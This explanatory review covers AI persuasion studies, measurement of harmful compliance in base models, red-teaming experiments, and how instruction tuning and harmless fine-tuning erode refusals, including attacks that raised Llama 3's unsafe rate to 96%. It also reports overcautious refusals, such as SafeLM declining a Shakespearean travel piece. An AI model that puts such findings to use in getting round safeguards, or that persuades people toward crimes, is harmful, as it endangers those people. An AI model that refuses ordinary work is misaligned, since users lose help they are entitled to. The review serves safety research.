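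### Cheap text and real audiences

These experiments are good evidence that by 2020 base models could write plausible propaganda at low cost, and that a competent editor improved it. It is harder to say whether this mattered outside a survey. CSET points out that the Russian campaign to interfere in the 2016 US election employed hundreds of people, so a tool that replaced many of its writers would have saved a lot of money. But a campaign also needs accounts that look genuine and an audience that pays attention. CSET recommended that defenders concentrate on fake accounts and other means of distribution, because readers can't reliably tell who wrote a text.

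None of the experiments tested extremist writing on its intended audience. Kreps and McCain recruited participants through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and their sample was better educated than the US population. Vice reported that CSET did not show its conspiracy texts to the public for ethical reasons. In the same article, Vice claimed that GPT-3 and a human partner could help turn online activity into real-world action. CSET's summary mentions only credible messages designed to prompt action, which is a much weaker claim.

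There is even less evidence of actual use. OpenAI's monitoring in 2019 covered places where amateurs talk openly, and McGuffie and Newhouse describe what extremists could do with GPT-3, not what they had done. The studies are therefore evidence of capability. They don't show that GPT-2 or GPT-3 radicalised anyone, but they give little reason to be confident that this never happened.

### Extremist requests to current chat models

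Researchers still can't ethically measure how extremist persuasion affects people, but they can measure whether a chat model agrees to attempt it. A team at the research organisation FAR.AI began measuring this in August 2025. The leading models refused nearly every direct request for help with a crime, but many agreed to persuade someone else to commit one. Even the most cautious model tried to persuade in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases.

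In February 2026, Kowal, Timm and colleagues repeated the test on three newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 now attempted persuasion on clearly harmful topics in almost no cases. Google's Gemini 3 Pro attempted it nearly every time, whereas its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had done so in 35% of cases. Rewording the instructions lowered Gemini 3 Pro's rate to 75%. Its rate was about 25% at the setting that allows more step-by-step reasoning, but reasoning effort made no difference to the other two models. All three models have since had successors, so the figures describe early 2026. They show that a developer can get the rate close to zero, and that a company's newer model can be much worse than its predecessor.

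GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of requests involving conspiracy theories or arguments for undermining human control of AI. Much of what CSET asked GPT-3 to write in 2021 would fall closer to this category than to incitement to murder, so even the best-behaved models in the test would probably have written some of it.

Open-weight chat models also answer some harmful requests. *The Safety Divide*, by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, reports how 17 open-weight models responded to ten antisemitic or dangerous requests. Almost certainly few, if any, were base models, since most showed recognisable refusal behaviour. The report counted as harmful 14% of answers to a request for Holocaust denial and 68% of answers about untraceable guns. No open-weight model refused one request that relied on an old antisemitic conspiracy theory. However,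 some of the dangerous answers were of little practical use, because when the models gave locations that could have helped someone plan an attack, they usually got them wrong.

ADL calls the study exploratory, and its scoring method is a good reason not to rely much on the exact percentages. A program searched the answers for words such as "weapon" and "racist", but an answer that condemns racism can also contain the word "racist". Human reviewers checked some of the results, but ADL acknowledges that some answers may still be misclassified. GPT-5 was scored as producing harmful content in 26% of its answers, and the older GPT-4o in none. ADL suggests this is partly because GPT-5 was trained to give a safe partial answer where GPT-4o would refuse. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b earned a nearly perfect score by refusing almost everything.

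### How persuasive tuned models have become

When current chat models agree to persuade, they seem to be much better at it than GPT-3 was. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared recent chat models with several groups of people in written conversations about British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a median length of 14 minutes. The table shows how many percentage points each human group shifted agreement, relative to a neutral chat, and how many more the AI models shifted it.

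| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | Lead of the AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, were paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000. No human edited the models' messages, but the researchers told the models to use a strategy that had worked well in earlier research.

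Most of the models' lead over the coached debaters seems to come from the quantity of information they gave. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers forced them to write at human length and speed, this fell to about 12 and the lead disappeared. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in earlier experiments, where factual richness mattered more than model size or tailoring a message to its reader. The two findings are not fully independent, because Hackenburg also led one of the main studies in that review. Accuracy mattered less than quantity. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants mostly failed to notice false claims, which were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Readers had been similarly forgiving of GPT-2's mistakes in 2019.

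The effect extended to behaviour in a separate experiment, where people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, however, the models' effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign would also struggle to get unpaid strangers to spend 15 minutes arguing in writing.

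Hackenburg and colleagues tested no base model, so comparing their results with those for GPT-3 means comparing studies with different topics, formats and participants. The comparison is still fairly strong evidence that recent chat models are more persuasive. GPT-3 needed favourable conditions and some human help to equal existing propaganda, while recent chat models beat selected and well-paid experts on their own. Newer models are also larger and better trained in general, so safety tuning may not have contributed to the gain. Instruction tuning probably did, because it lets a model hold a conversation and keep to an assigned goal.

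In 2019 OpenAI could hope to limit the risk by holding back its most fluent model. Fluent and persuasive models are now widely available, so whether a model refuses to write extremist propaganda matters more. Refusals protect much less against ordinary political persuasion. The models in these experiments argued about government policy and asked for donations to a children's charity, and a developer would have little reason to train a model to refuse either task.

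## Measuring compliance in models that do not follow instructions

Researchers usually measure compliance by sending a model a list of harmful requests and counting its refusals. This method suits chat models, which nearly always either refuse a request or try to fulfil it. A base model may also repeat the request, write more requests like it, or continue with a news story about the crime. Counting everything except a refusal as compliance will therefore make a base model look more harmful than it is. Testing only with bare requests can make it look less harmful than it is, because a base model that doesn't answer a bare question may answer the same question inside a dialogue.

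### How often base models answer

Mathematics questions show how often base models fail to answer when refusals are not a factor. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 mathematics questions with no surrounding text. Another language model judged whether each response attempted an answer, right or wrong, or only continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base, a much larger model, answered least often, and the researchers called it "a nearly pure base model". The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the question followed a short description of a conversation between a user and an assistant.

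The wording around a question can also change how capable a model seems. The table gives average scores for the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics tests.

| What surrounded the question | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.2 |
| Qwen's own chat format, with an instruction to reason step by step | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples | 23.8 |
| A described conversation, in a format from another developer | 0.0 |

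The weights were the same in all four tests, but a tester who tried only the last format would have concluded that the model could not do mathematics. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained it on questions joined directly to their answers, which would explain why it did best with no framing. Llama and DeepSeek did better with the conversation format, so no single format is a fair test of every base model.

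### Scoring three outcomes

The easiest way to score responses is to search them for stock phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) describes a typical version, which counts any response other than an error message as a success for the attacker if it has at least ten characters and contains none of 30 refusal phrases. This rule counts a response as compliant even if it only repeats the harmful request word for word.

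Two studies compared keyword scoring with the majority verdict of three human experts, and also tested GPT-4 as a judge. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) used 300 prompts and responses, and *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) used 100. A false alarm here is a response that the scorer counted as a harmful success but the experts did not.

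| Study | Scorer | Agreement with experts | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues | Keywords | 56.0% | 64.2% |
| Chao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% |
| *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness* | Keywords | 62.0% | 53.2% |
| *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness* | GPT-4 | 92.0% | 4.8% |

A third of the examples in the 2024 study came from a set of harmless requests. A keyword scorer counts a helpful answer to a harmless request as a success, which probably accounts for some of its false alarms. The newer study took its examples from a set of harmful requests, and the keyword scorer still counted more than half of the unsuccessful responses as successes.

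A language model is a better judge, but much of its accuracy may come from recognising obvious refusals. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) tested several judges on a set of responses with the refusals already removed. The JailbreakBench judge had a precision of only 64.7%, meaning that human labellers disagreed with about one in three of the successes it reported. Base models produce a lot of text that is neither a refusal nor an answer, so their output is likely to be even harder to score.

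Even with a good refusal detector, a two-way score can mislead. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, define the compliance rate as one minus the share of requests that a model refuses. That is a reasonable shortcut for the tuned models they studied. For base models, a scorer needs a third category:

- A **refusal** declines the request.
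- **Off-task text** neither declines the request nor attempts it. This includes copied requests, invented questions and drift.
- An **attempted answer** tries to do what the request asks, however badly.

If $R$ is the share of refusals and $O$ the share of off-task text, the compliance rate is

$$C = 1 - R - O.$$

A two-way score reports $1 - R$, which equals $C + O$. It therefore overstates compliance by exactly the share of off-task text.

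Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests to an imaginary base model and an imaginary chat model.

| Outcome | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 10 | 78 |
| Off-task text | 70 | 2 |
| Attempted answer | 20 | 20 |
| Compliance, two-way score | 90% | 22% |
| Compliance, three-way score | 20% | 20% |

Both models attempt only 20 answers, but for different reasons. The chat model interprets nearly all the requests correctly and refuses most of them. The base model seldom refuses, but its compliance is low because its text usually strays from the request. It responds to 30 requests and attempts to answer 20 of them.

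This difference matters if the tester improves the framing. Suppose a dialogue format cuts the base model's off-task responses from 70 to 10 out of 100, and the model still attempts two answers for every refusal. It now attempts 60 answers instead of 20, so its compliance rate has tripled with no change to its weights. The chat model produces almost no off-task text, so its rate has little room to rise in this way. A compliance rate for a base model therefore means little unless the tester also reports the share of off-task text and the prompt format.

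Some developers already sort chat models' responses into more than two categories. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) classifies responses to 100,000 mostly harmless user prompts as refusals, pivots, requests for clarification or answers. The Beam model refused 2.3% of the prompts, pivoted on 1.1% and asked for clarification on another 1.1%. Pivots and requests for clarification were together almost as common as refusals, even in a model built to follow instructions.

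### Human attackers in 2022

A person in conversation with a base model can rephrase a question or steer the model back when it drifts. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues used this approach at Anthropic in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). They recruited 324 US crowdworkers for red teaming, which means trying to make a system misbehave. The workers chose their own topics and made 38,961 attempts, usually in conversations of one to four turns. At each turn they saw two responses and picked the more harmful one, without knowing which model they were talking to.

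The study covered four kinds of model, each with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

| Kind of model | How it worked | Attempts | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A base model that first saw one sample conversation | 5,152 | No clear change |
| Prompted | A base model that first saw 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 21,957 | No clear change |
| Filtered | The prompted model wrote 16 responses, and the worker saw the two that a scoring model rated least harmful | 3,981 | No clear change |
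| Feedback-trained | Reinforcement learning taught the prompted model to earn high ratings from the scoring model | 7,871 | Harder to attack |

The size effects in the table are based on the least harmless response in each conversation, as rated by the scoring model. The filtered models were the hardest to attack overall, though the researchers thought this was partly because these models gave evasive responses. At 52 billion parameters, the feedback-trained model was equally hard to attack. The prompted models were not significantly harder to attack than the plain ones. This surprised the researchers, because the same 14 examples had made their models less toxic in earlier tests. Those tests used fixed prompts, which put less pressure on a model than a person who can change tactics.

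The result for feedback training is weaker evidence because the scoring model that rated the conversations had also supplied the ratings in training, so the feedback-trained models had been trained to do well on this particular measure. The workers also rated their own success, and by those ratings no kind of model became clearly harder to attack as it grew. Success was also difficult to judge. When other people reviewed 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement with the original workers and one another was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised it to 0.49.

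The study did not measure compliance rates, because an attack could count as successful whether it produced an insult or dangerous advice. It does show that people can test a base model in conversation with very little framing, since one sample conversation made the base models usable enough for workers to attack them thousands of times. A larger base model was no safer under these attacks, so any added resistance in this experiment came from later training or from filtering the responses.

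### Refusals in three base models

Compliance tests often assume that a base model has not learned to refuse. *Base LLMs refuse too* tested this assumption in 2024 on three small base models: Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and LLaMA 1 (7 billion). The researchers sent the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories of misuse, to each base model and to a chat model built on it. They always took the model's most probable next token, so the responses involved no random sampling.

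| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Base models, average | 48% | 3% |
| Chat models, average | 90% | 3% |

The base models refused harmful requests more often than harmless ones, so they were not producing apologetic phrases at random. They must have been responding to something in the harmful requests, either the harm itself or the alarming words that tend to accompany it. The harmless requests in the post apparently came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, so they differ from the harmful ones in topic as well. JailbreakBench also contains 100 harmless requests that match the topics of the harmful ones, and these could help separate the two explanations.

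Kissane and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it began with a common phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". They also read some of the responses as a check. They expected this method to miss some refusals, especially from base models, whose wording varies more.

For this reason, the 48% average refusal rate implies only a rough ceiling of 52% on compliance. In the three-way scheme, the average compliance rate is 52% minus the share of off-task text, which the post does not report. Some text was off-task, since LLaMA 1 sometimes just repeated the instruction. Any missed refusals would lower the compliance rate further.

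The prompt format also had a large effect. Qwen's base model worked with the chat format of its tuned version, but Gemma's base model, given the Gemma chat format, mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense. The researchers renamed the second speaker from "model" to "assistant", added colons after the names, and used this new format for the test. With the original format, a keyword scorer would have found few refusals, and a two-way score would have shown high compliance even though the model was hardly answering anything.

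A later check on another base model, Pythia 12B, gave a more extreme result. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests, and often produced nonsense, when the prompt added only the labels "User" and "Assistant" around the request. It refused 100% when the prompt opened with a sentence describing a curious user and an AI assistant who gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, although that sentence did not mention safety or refusal.

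Many of these were "incompetent refusals", in which the model claims that it does not understand or is unable to help. LLaMA 1 also gave them. Keyword scoring counts them because they begin with the same phrases as principled refusals, but the model might respond the same way to harmless requests. The comment reporting the Pythia result gives no refusal rate for harmless requests with the same opening sentence, so the 100% may partly reflect the model imitating a polite but incapable machine.

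Kissane and colleagues warn against relying on the exact rates, because small changes to a prompt can greatly alter what a base model writes. Their more modest conclusion, that some base models often refuse harmful requests without safety tuning, is well supported. They also credit an earlier paper with finding refusals in the base versions of Llama 2 7B and the first Gemma 7B.

### Where the refusals come from

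The most obvious explanation for the behavior of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 is that chatbot transcripts leaked into their training data, since both were trained on text collected after ChatGPT's release. Qwen's developers may also have added instruction data, as they did for Qwen2.

Chatbot transcripts in the training data cannot explain why LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests. All its web text dates from before November 2022, and the rest of its data, less than 10% of the total, is material such as books and code that probably contained no chatbot refusals. Transcripts also cannot explain Pythia's refusals, because Pythia learned from the Pile, a public text collection from 2020.

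Filtering could produce refusals indirectly. If a developer removes documents in which someone answers a harmful request, a larger share of the remaining harmful requests will be followed by a refusal. A base model trained on the filtered text would then learn that such requests are usually refused. One reader of the post proposed this explanation for Gemma 2, whose developers had filtered out unsafe text, but became less confident in it after considering LLaMA 1.

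Base models may learn to refuse from ordinary human writing. People decline improper requests in novels, advice columns and forum threads, and they often say they can't help simply because they don't know how. A base model predicts what the next speaker is likely to say, and someone described as an assistant is likely to turn down a request for help with a crime. Another reader pointed out that a base model would probably predict fewer refusals from a "henchman". If so, a base model's refusal rate depends on the character the prompt leads it to imitate, which fits Pythia's jump from 13% to 100%.

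These explanations are compatible, and the older models help distinguish between them. LLaMA 1 and Pythia show that a base model can learn to refuse without chatbot transcripts, so refusals alone don't prove that a developer secretly safety-tuned a model or trained it on a chatbot's output. We can't tell from these two models how much transcripts and filtering contribute to refusals in newer models. Tuning also seems to have changed the internal mechanism behind refusals more in LLaMA 1 than in Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, although LLaMA 1's lower ability could explain some of the difference.

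*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) comes close to a controlled experiment in which otherwise similar base models are trained on different text. It trained its own base models and added short reflections on safety to the pretraining text of some of them. On a test of harmful completions, the ordinary base model produced harmful text 9.89% of the time, compared with 2.92% for a model trained with the reflections and 1.01% for a variant of the same method. None of the models had been instruction-tuned yet, so the difference must have come from the pretraining text. Because the safety text was added deliberately, the result doesn't show how much safety text included by accident has affected public models.

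Safety training at this stage can also make a model refuse too much. The same paper reports that SafeLM, an earlier model with safety-focused pretraining, refused to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style on the grounds that the style was inappropriate.

### Newer base models

There are few published tests of recent base models, and most are small parts of papers on other topics. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, Peng, Rong and colleagues (2026) mainly study how the context of a request can weaken refusals, but they also sent 200 harmful requests directly to three base models and their tuned versions.

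| Share of requests refused | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the base version | 97.5% | 47.5% | 29.5% |
| By the tuned version | 100.0% | 96.0% | 85.5% |

Qwen3.5's base version refused a larger share of these requests than the tuned versions of Llama and Ministral did. Peng and colleagues suggest that filtering or deliberate safety examples in pretraining may be responsible. A "base" model like this is quite different from GPT-2 or Pythia. The comparison counts only refusals, so it is unclear how many of the other 70.5% of Ministral's base responses were attempted answers.

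Not all newer base models refuse harmful requests. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo, the Allen Institute's open model family, at five stages of training. The base checkpoint rarely refused 60 harmful requests from AdvBench. The next checkpoint, trained on example answers, refused nearly all of them, as did the three after it, so nearly all of OLMo's refusal seems to come from the first stage of tuning. Every OLMo model came out after ChatGPT, so exposure to later web text does not make a base model refuse reliably.

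Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closer to a three-way score in *SafeEvo*. They removed any copy of the request from the start of each response and cut off the text where the model began inventing another conversation turn. A program then searched the first 150 characters for refusal phrases, and a safety classifier separately labeled the response as harmful or not. These are the results for two base models on 159 requests from HarmBench, another standard set.

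| Base model | Refusals | Harmful answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 55.35% | 48.43% | 103.78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.01% | 32.70% | 93.71% |

Llama's refusal and harmful-answer rates add up to more than 100%, so some responses counted as both. A response might open with an apology and then help anyway, or the classifier might flag a refusal by mistake. For Qwen2.5, at least 6% of responses were neither. The share of off-task text could be higher for both models, because responses counted twice offset those counted as neither in the total. Separate scores are still more informative than subtracting refusals from 100%, which would have given Qwen2.5 a compliance rate of 39% instead of about 33%.

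The choice of requests can matter more than the scoring. In the same paper, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful answers was 7.5% on AdvBench, about 34% in a second HarmBench run and 61.5% on XSTest's harmful requests, which are worded like innocent questions. Llama 3's rates were 52.9%, 50.3% and 64.5%. Qwen2.5 therefore looks far safer than Llama 3 on AdvBench, but the two are almost level on XSTest. AdvBench has circulated since 2023, so Qwen2.5's training data may include similar requests followed by refusals. Qwen2.5 may also recognise bluntly worded requests more easily. Both base models rarely refused XSTest's harmless questions (5.2% for Qwen2.5 and 0.8% for Llama 3).

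Yu and colleagues also wanted to include Mistral 7B, but its base version did not reliably follow the instruction format, so they used the instruction-tuned version for their training experiments. Their detailed refusal results also come from that version, although the paper in places describes Mistral as only pretrained. The substitution is understandable, because base models that drift from the instructions are hard to test. But if researchers replace such models, the evidence will be biased, since published refusal and compliance rates will come mostly from base models that already behave like assistants.

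## Instruction tuning without safety examples

A base model attempts few harmful requests partly because much of its output drifts off topic. Instruction tuning removes most of that drift. If every response is classed as a refusal, off-task text or compliance, then responses that would have been off task become either refusals or attempted answers, depending on the training examples.

If every example pairs a request with an attempt to fulfil it, training makes the model more likely to attempt any request, including harmful kinds that never appeared in the data. A base model that had learned some refusals from ordinary text may even lose them. Harmful compliance could therefore rise above the base model's level even though the developer added no harmful examples. Similarly, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to.

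### LLaMA models tuned on everyday instructions

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, tested how a model tuned without safety examples behaves and how many such examples it takes to change that behavior. They drew 20,000 instructions at random from a cleaned version of Alpaca, whose answers an OpenAI model had written. They tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on these alone, and then on the same instructions plus 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples. To make the safety examples, they took questions from the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues had collected. GPT-3.5 reworded the questions as instructions and wrote safe responses, mostly refusals, which the researchers reviewed by hand.

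The researchers scored harm in three ways. A classifier trained on crowdworkers' ratings gave each response a score from 0 to 4, and OpenAI's moderation service gave it a score from 0 to 1. Two of the researchers also compared pairs of responses without knowing which model had written each one. Because the classifier had been trained only on attacks, it rated good answers to ordinary instructions as harmful. The researchers corrected this by training a second version with 2,000 harmless examples, and its scores showed the same effect of safety tuning.

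In a manual check, LLaMA 7B tuned without safety examples gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000, roughly 2% to 5% of the training set, were enough to reduce it substantially. General ability hardly changed. On BoolQ, a reading test, the model scored 77.16 with no safety examples and 77.09 with 2,000. LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B showed similar patterns.

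Safety examples phrased as questions gave less protection against harmful instructions than examples phrased as instructions. Even the model trained without safety examples gave safe responses when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it usually argued for the same claim when told to.

### Comparing the tuned model with its base

The text and tables of *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* give no score for LLaMA before tuning, so the 44 unsafe responses don't by themselves show that instruction tuning increased compliance. In another study, Kissane and colleagues found that the base version of LLaMA 7B refused about half of a set of harmful requests, so it attempted at most about half. After tuning on Alpaca, 88% of the responses in Bianchi's hand check were unsafe. The gap is large and in the expected direction, but it isn't a measurement of tuning's effect, because the two studies used different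 requests, prompt formats and scoring.

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) scored the base model Llama 3 8B on 520 harmful requests and compared it with versions tuned on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 safety examples. The table gives the results for the base model and for a version whose safety examples were fixed refusals.

| Responses to 520 harmful requests | Base model | Tuned with fixed refusals |
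|---|---|---|
| Refused, deflected or gave no harmful content | 224 | 315 |
| Engaged with the request | 296 | 205 |
| Gave fairly specific harmful content | about 143 | about 122 |
| Specific responses as a share of those that engaged | 48% | 60% |

The tuned model engaged less often, as its safety examples trained it to, but when it did engage, its response was more often specific. This fits the idea that learning to follow instructions turns vague text into answers. The evidence is thin, though, because the two shares were almost equal, at about 11% and 10%, under a stricter threshold for specificity. The first row also mixes real refusals with drift. Because the tuned model had safety examples, the comparison can't show what instruction tuning would have done alone.

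### Training for helpfulness alone

Anthropic's early work comes closer to isolating the effect. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues collected two separate sets of human preferences. For one set, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two responses. For the other, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful one, which the researchers treated as the worse response. The researchers trained reward models on these choices, then used the reward models to train assistants of up to 52 billion parameters.

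A reward model trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness preferences did much worse than chance on the other kind. A helpfulness model that had simply learned nothing about harm would have scored near chance. When someone asks for help with a crime, the response that looks most helpful is often the most harmful, so a reward for helpfulness tends to favour it. Training on that reward could therefore push a model towards compliance more directly than training on example answers that never mention crime.

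The researchers described the assistants trained only for helpfulness as "far easier to red-team" than those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. The assistants trained on both were also very helpful, and much less harmful. A follow-up, *Constitutional AI* (2022), found that a helpfulness-only model became more harmful as training continued, while models also trained for harmlessness became less harmful, although the harm scores may not have been well calibrated.

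Neither paper measured the rise from a raw base model. The training started from a model that behaved much like a base model prompted with sample dialogues featuring a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Ganguli and colleagues found that such prompting did not make a base model significantly harder to attack, so the starting model was probably not much safer than a raw base model. Given this finding and the LLaMA results, instruction tuning without refusals probably increases harmful compliance, but a clean test would score the same base model before and after tuning and count off-task text separately.

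Once a model has learned to comply, the behaviour can be hard to change. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small open model for Brazilian Portuguese that complied with harmful requests after instruction tuning. Its developers tried three times to change this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, but no attempt worked. In one attempt, the model learned to rank the training pairs almost perfectly, yet its own responses did not change. DPO compares the probabilities of two complete responses. Training can therefore make a refusal more likely relative to a harmful answer while the opening words of compliance remain the most likely, so the model still writes them.

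### Refusals inherited from other chatbots

The main objection to this claim is that much instruction data comes from chatbots that already refuse harmful requests. A developer who never set out to include safety examples may still train on hundreds of refusals. Bianchi and colleagues give the example of Vicuna, which was trained on conversations shared by ChatGPT users and inherited some of ChatGPT's refusals.

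They also tested Guanaco, a model tuned on part of the Open Assistant dataset, and counted 24 unsafe responses out of 50, compared with 44 for LLaMA tuned on Alpaca. They took this as a sign that Open Assistant contains some safety data. But Guanaco's prompt may explain part of the difference, because it opened with almost the same sentence that had led Pythia, an untuned base model, to refuse every harmful request. Many of Guanaco's responses also warned that something might be illegal but then suggested ways to do it.

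The objection limits the claim but doesn't refute it. Inherited refusals make a model safer than its developer intended, so they can hide the effect of instruction tuning but can't cause it. Data from another company's model also doesn't always include enough refusals. An OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's answers, for example, and they contained too few. Whether the training data contain refusals predicts whether a model will comply, and a developer who hasn't checked the data may not know.

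Ordinary instruction data can also contain examples that weaken safety. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that training a small Qwen 3 model on a filtered version of an open instruction set cut the success rate of one kind of attack from about 48% to 37%, with no loss on general benchmarks. Removing examples at random did not help.

### Safety scores at each stage of training

The open training project *Tulu 3* (2024) published scores for each checkpoint, so readers can follow safety through later training. The project trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models first on example answers, then with DPO, and finally with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. About 12% of the prompts in the first stage concerned safety or other requests that a model should decline. The scores below are averages over six safety tests, and higher is safer.

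| Model built on Llama 3.1 | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 after example answers | 93.1 | 94.4 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 87.2 | 89.0 |
| Tulu 3, final | 85.5 | 88.3 |
| Meta's own Instruct model | 75.2 | 76.5 |
| Hermes 3, from Nous Research | not listed | 57.9 |

The stage-by-stage results begin with the first tuned checkpoint, so they don't show whether the base models were more or less safe than the tuned ones. The OLMo checkpoints began to refuse reliably after the first stage of tuning, but this is only partial evidence because that test counted refusals and not attempted answers.

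All the 70-billion-parameter models in the table share a base model, yet their scores range from 57.9 to 94.4, so the whole difference comes from later training. One can infer little about a model's safety from the label "instruction-tuned" without knowing what was in the tuning data.

Tulu 3 was safest after the first training stage, and its safety declined as its average over all benchmarks rose (from 60.6 to 65.1 for the smaller model). Safety prompts made up about 15% of the prompts available for the DPO stage, so a shortage of them doesn't seem to be the reason. Perhaps the preferences used in that stage favored fuller answers over more cautious ones. The final stage rewarded only correct answers, and safety declined only slightly further.

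### Harmless training after safety tuning

Unlike a base model that was never taught to refuse, a safety-tuned model may stop refusing after further training. Businesses often train such models on their own material, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, measured how this affects safety when all the new data are harmless. They trained tuned versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 on each of four datasets and then asked 5,000 harmful questions. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

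| Further training | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.44 | 16.00 | 4.12 |
| Singapore culture | 4.10 | 21.74 | 4.44 |
| Medicine | 15.34 | 41.16 | 11.12 |
| Python programming | 4.32 | 29.76 | 3.22 |
| Science and mathematics | 3.74 | 46.70 | 5.62 |

Mistral, initially the least safe of the three models, became less safe every time. Llama 3 and Qwen2 became clearly less safe only after training on the medical data. Training on harmless data can therefore weaken safety, but it doesn't always.

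A company that tests its customised model only with direct questions could miss some of the damage to its safety. The researchers also used 5,000 questions that included attempts to get around refusals. After training on the programming data, Llama 3's rate of unsafe answers stayed at about 4% on direct questions but rose from 37% to 73% on the 5,000 questions. After training on the medical data, the rate on the 5,000 questions reached 96%.

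The style of the answers affected safety. The Singapore dataset, which did little harm, had neatly itemised answers, so Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the other datasets in that style without changing their meaning. With rewritten medical data, Llama 3's rate on direct questions fell from 15.34% to 4.50%, and with rewritten science data Mistral's fell from 46.70% to 12.24%. Qwen2, however, became slightly less safe with the rewritten programming data. Style also can't be the whole explanation, because thousands of answers in the Singapore dataset contained phrases such as "as an AI", which the researchers think reinforced the identity the models had learned in safety tuning. If so, these phrases helped to preserve refusals, much as leftover chatbot language helped to create them in Vicuna.

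### Which safety answers last

Zhang and colleagues studied both problems in sequence, starting from base models. They tuned Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, varying only the responses to the harmful ones. One version learned stock refusals, another learned the responses of an existing chat model, and a third learned explanations, written by the matching chat model, of why each request was harmful. The researchers had first made the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 chat models less likely to refuse, but left Mistral's unchanged because it had no safety training. After this tuning, they trained every version on 10,000 harmless Alpaca instructions. The table gives the percentage of responses to harmful requests that a language model judged harmful before and after this last step.

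| Safety responses learned | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusals | 49 → 75 | 24 → 87 | 42 → 80 |
| A chat model's responses | 47 → 64 | 18 → 73 | 38 → 69 |
| Explanations | 29 → 59 | 11 → 70 | 35 → 61 |

The models trained on explanations were the safest in all three cases. Zhang and colleagues argue that a stock refusal is an "outlier", a single unlikely sentence that a model learns to attach to many different requests. They found that a model learns a stock refusal about as fast as an arbitrary unrelated sentence, within roughly 100 training steps. In the part of the network they examined, training on stock refusals also changed the weights much more than training on explanations did. A stock refusal may be easy to overwrite because it is so loosely connected to the rest of what the model has learned.

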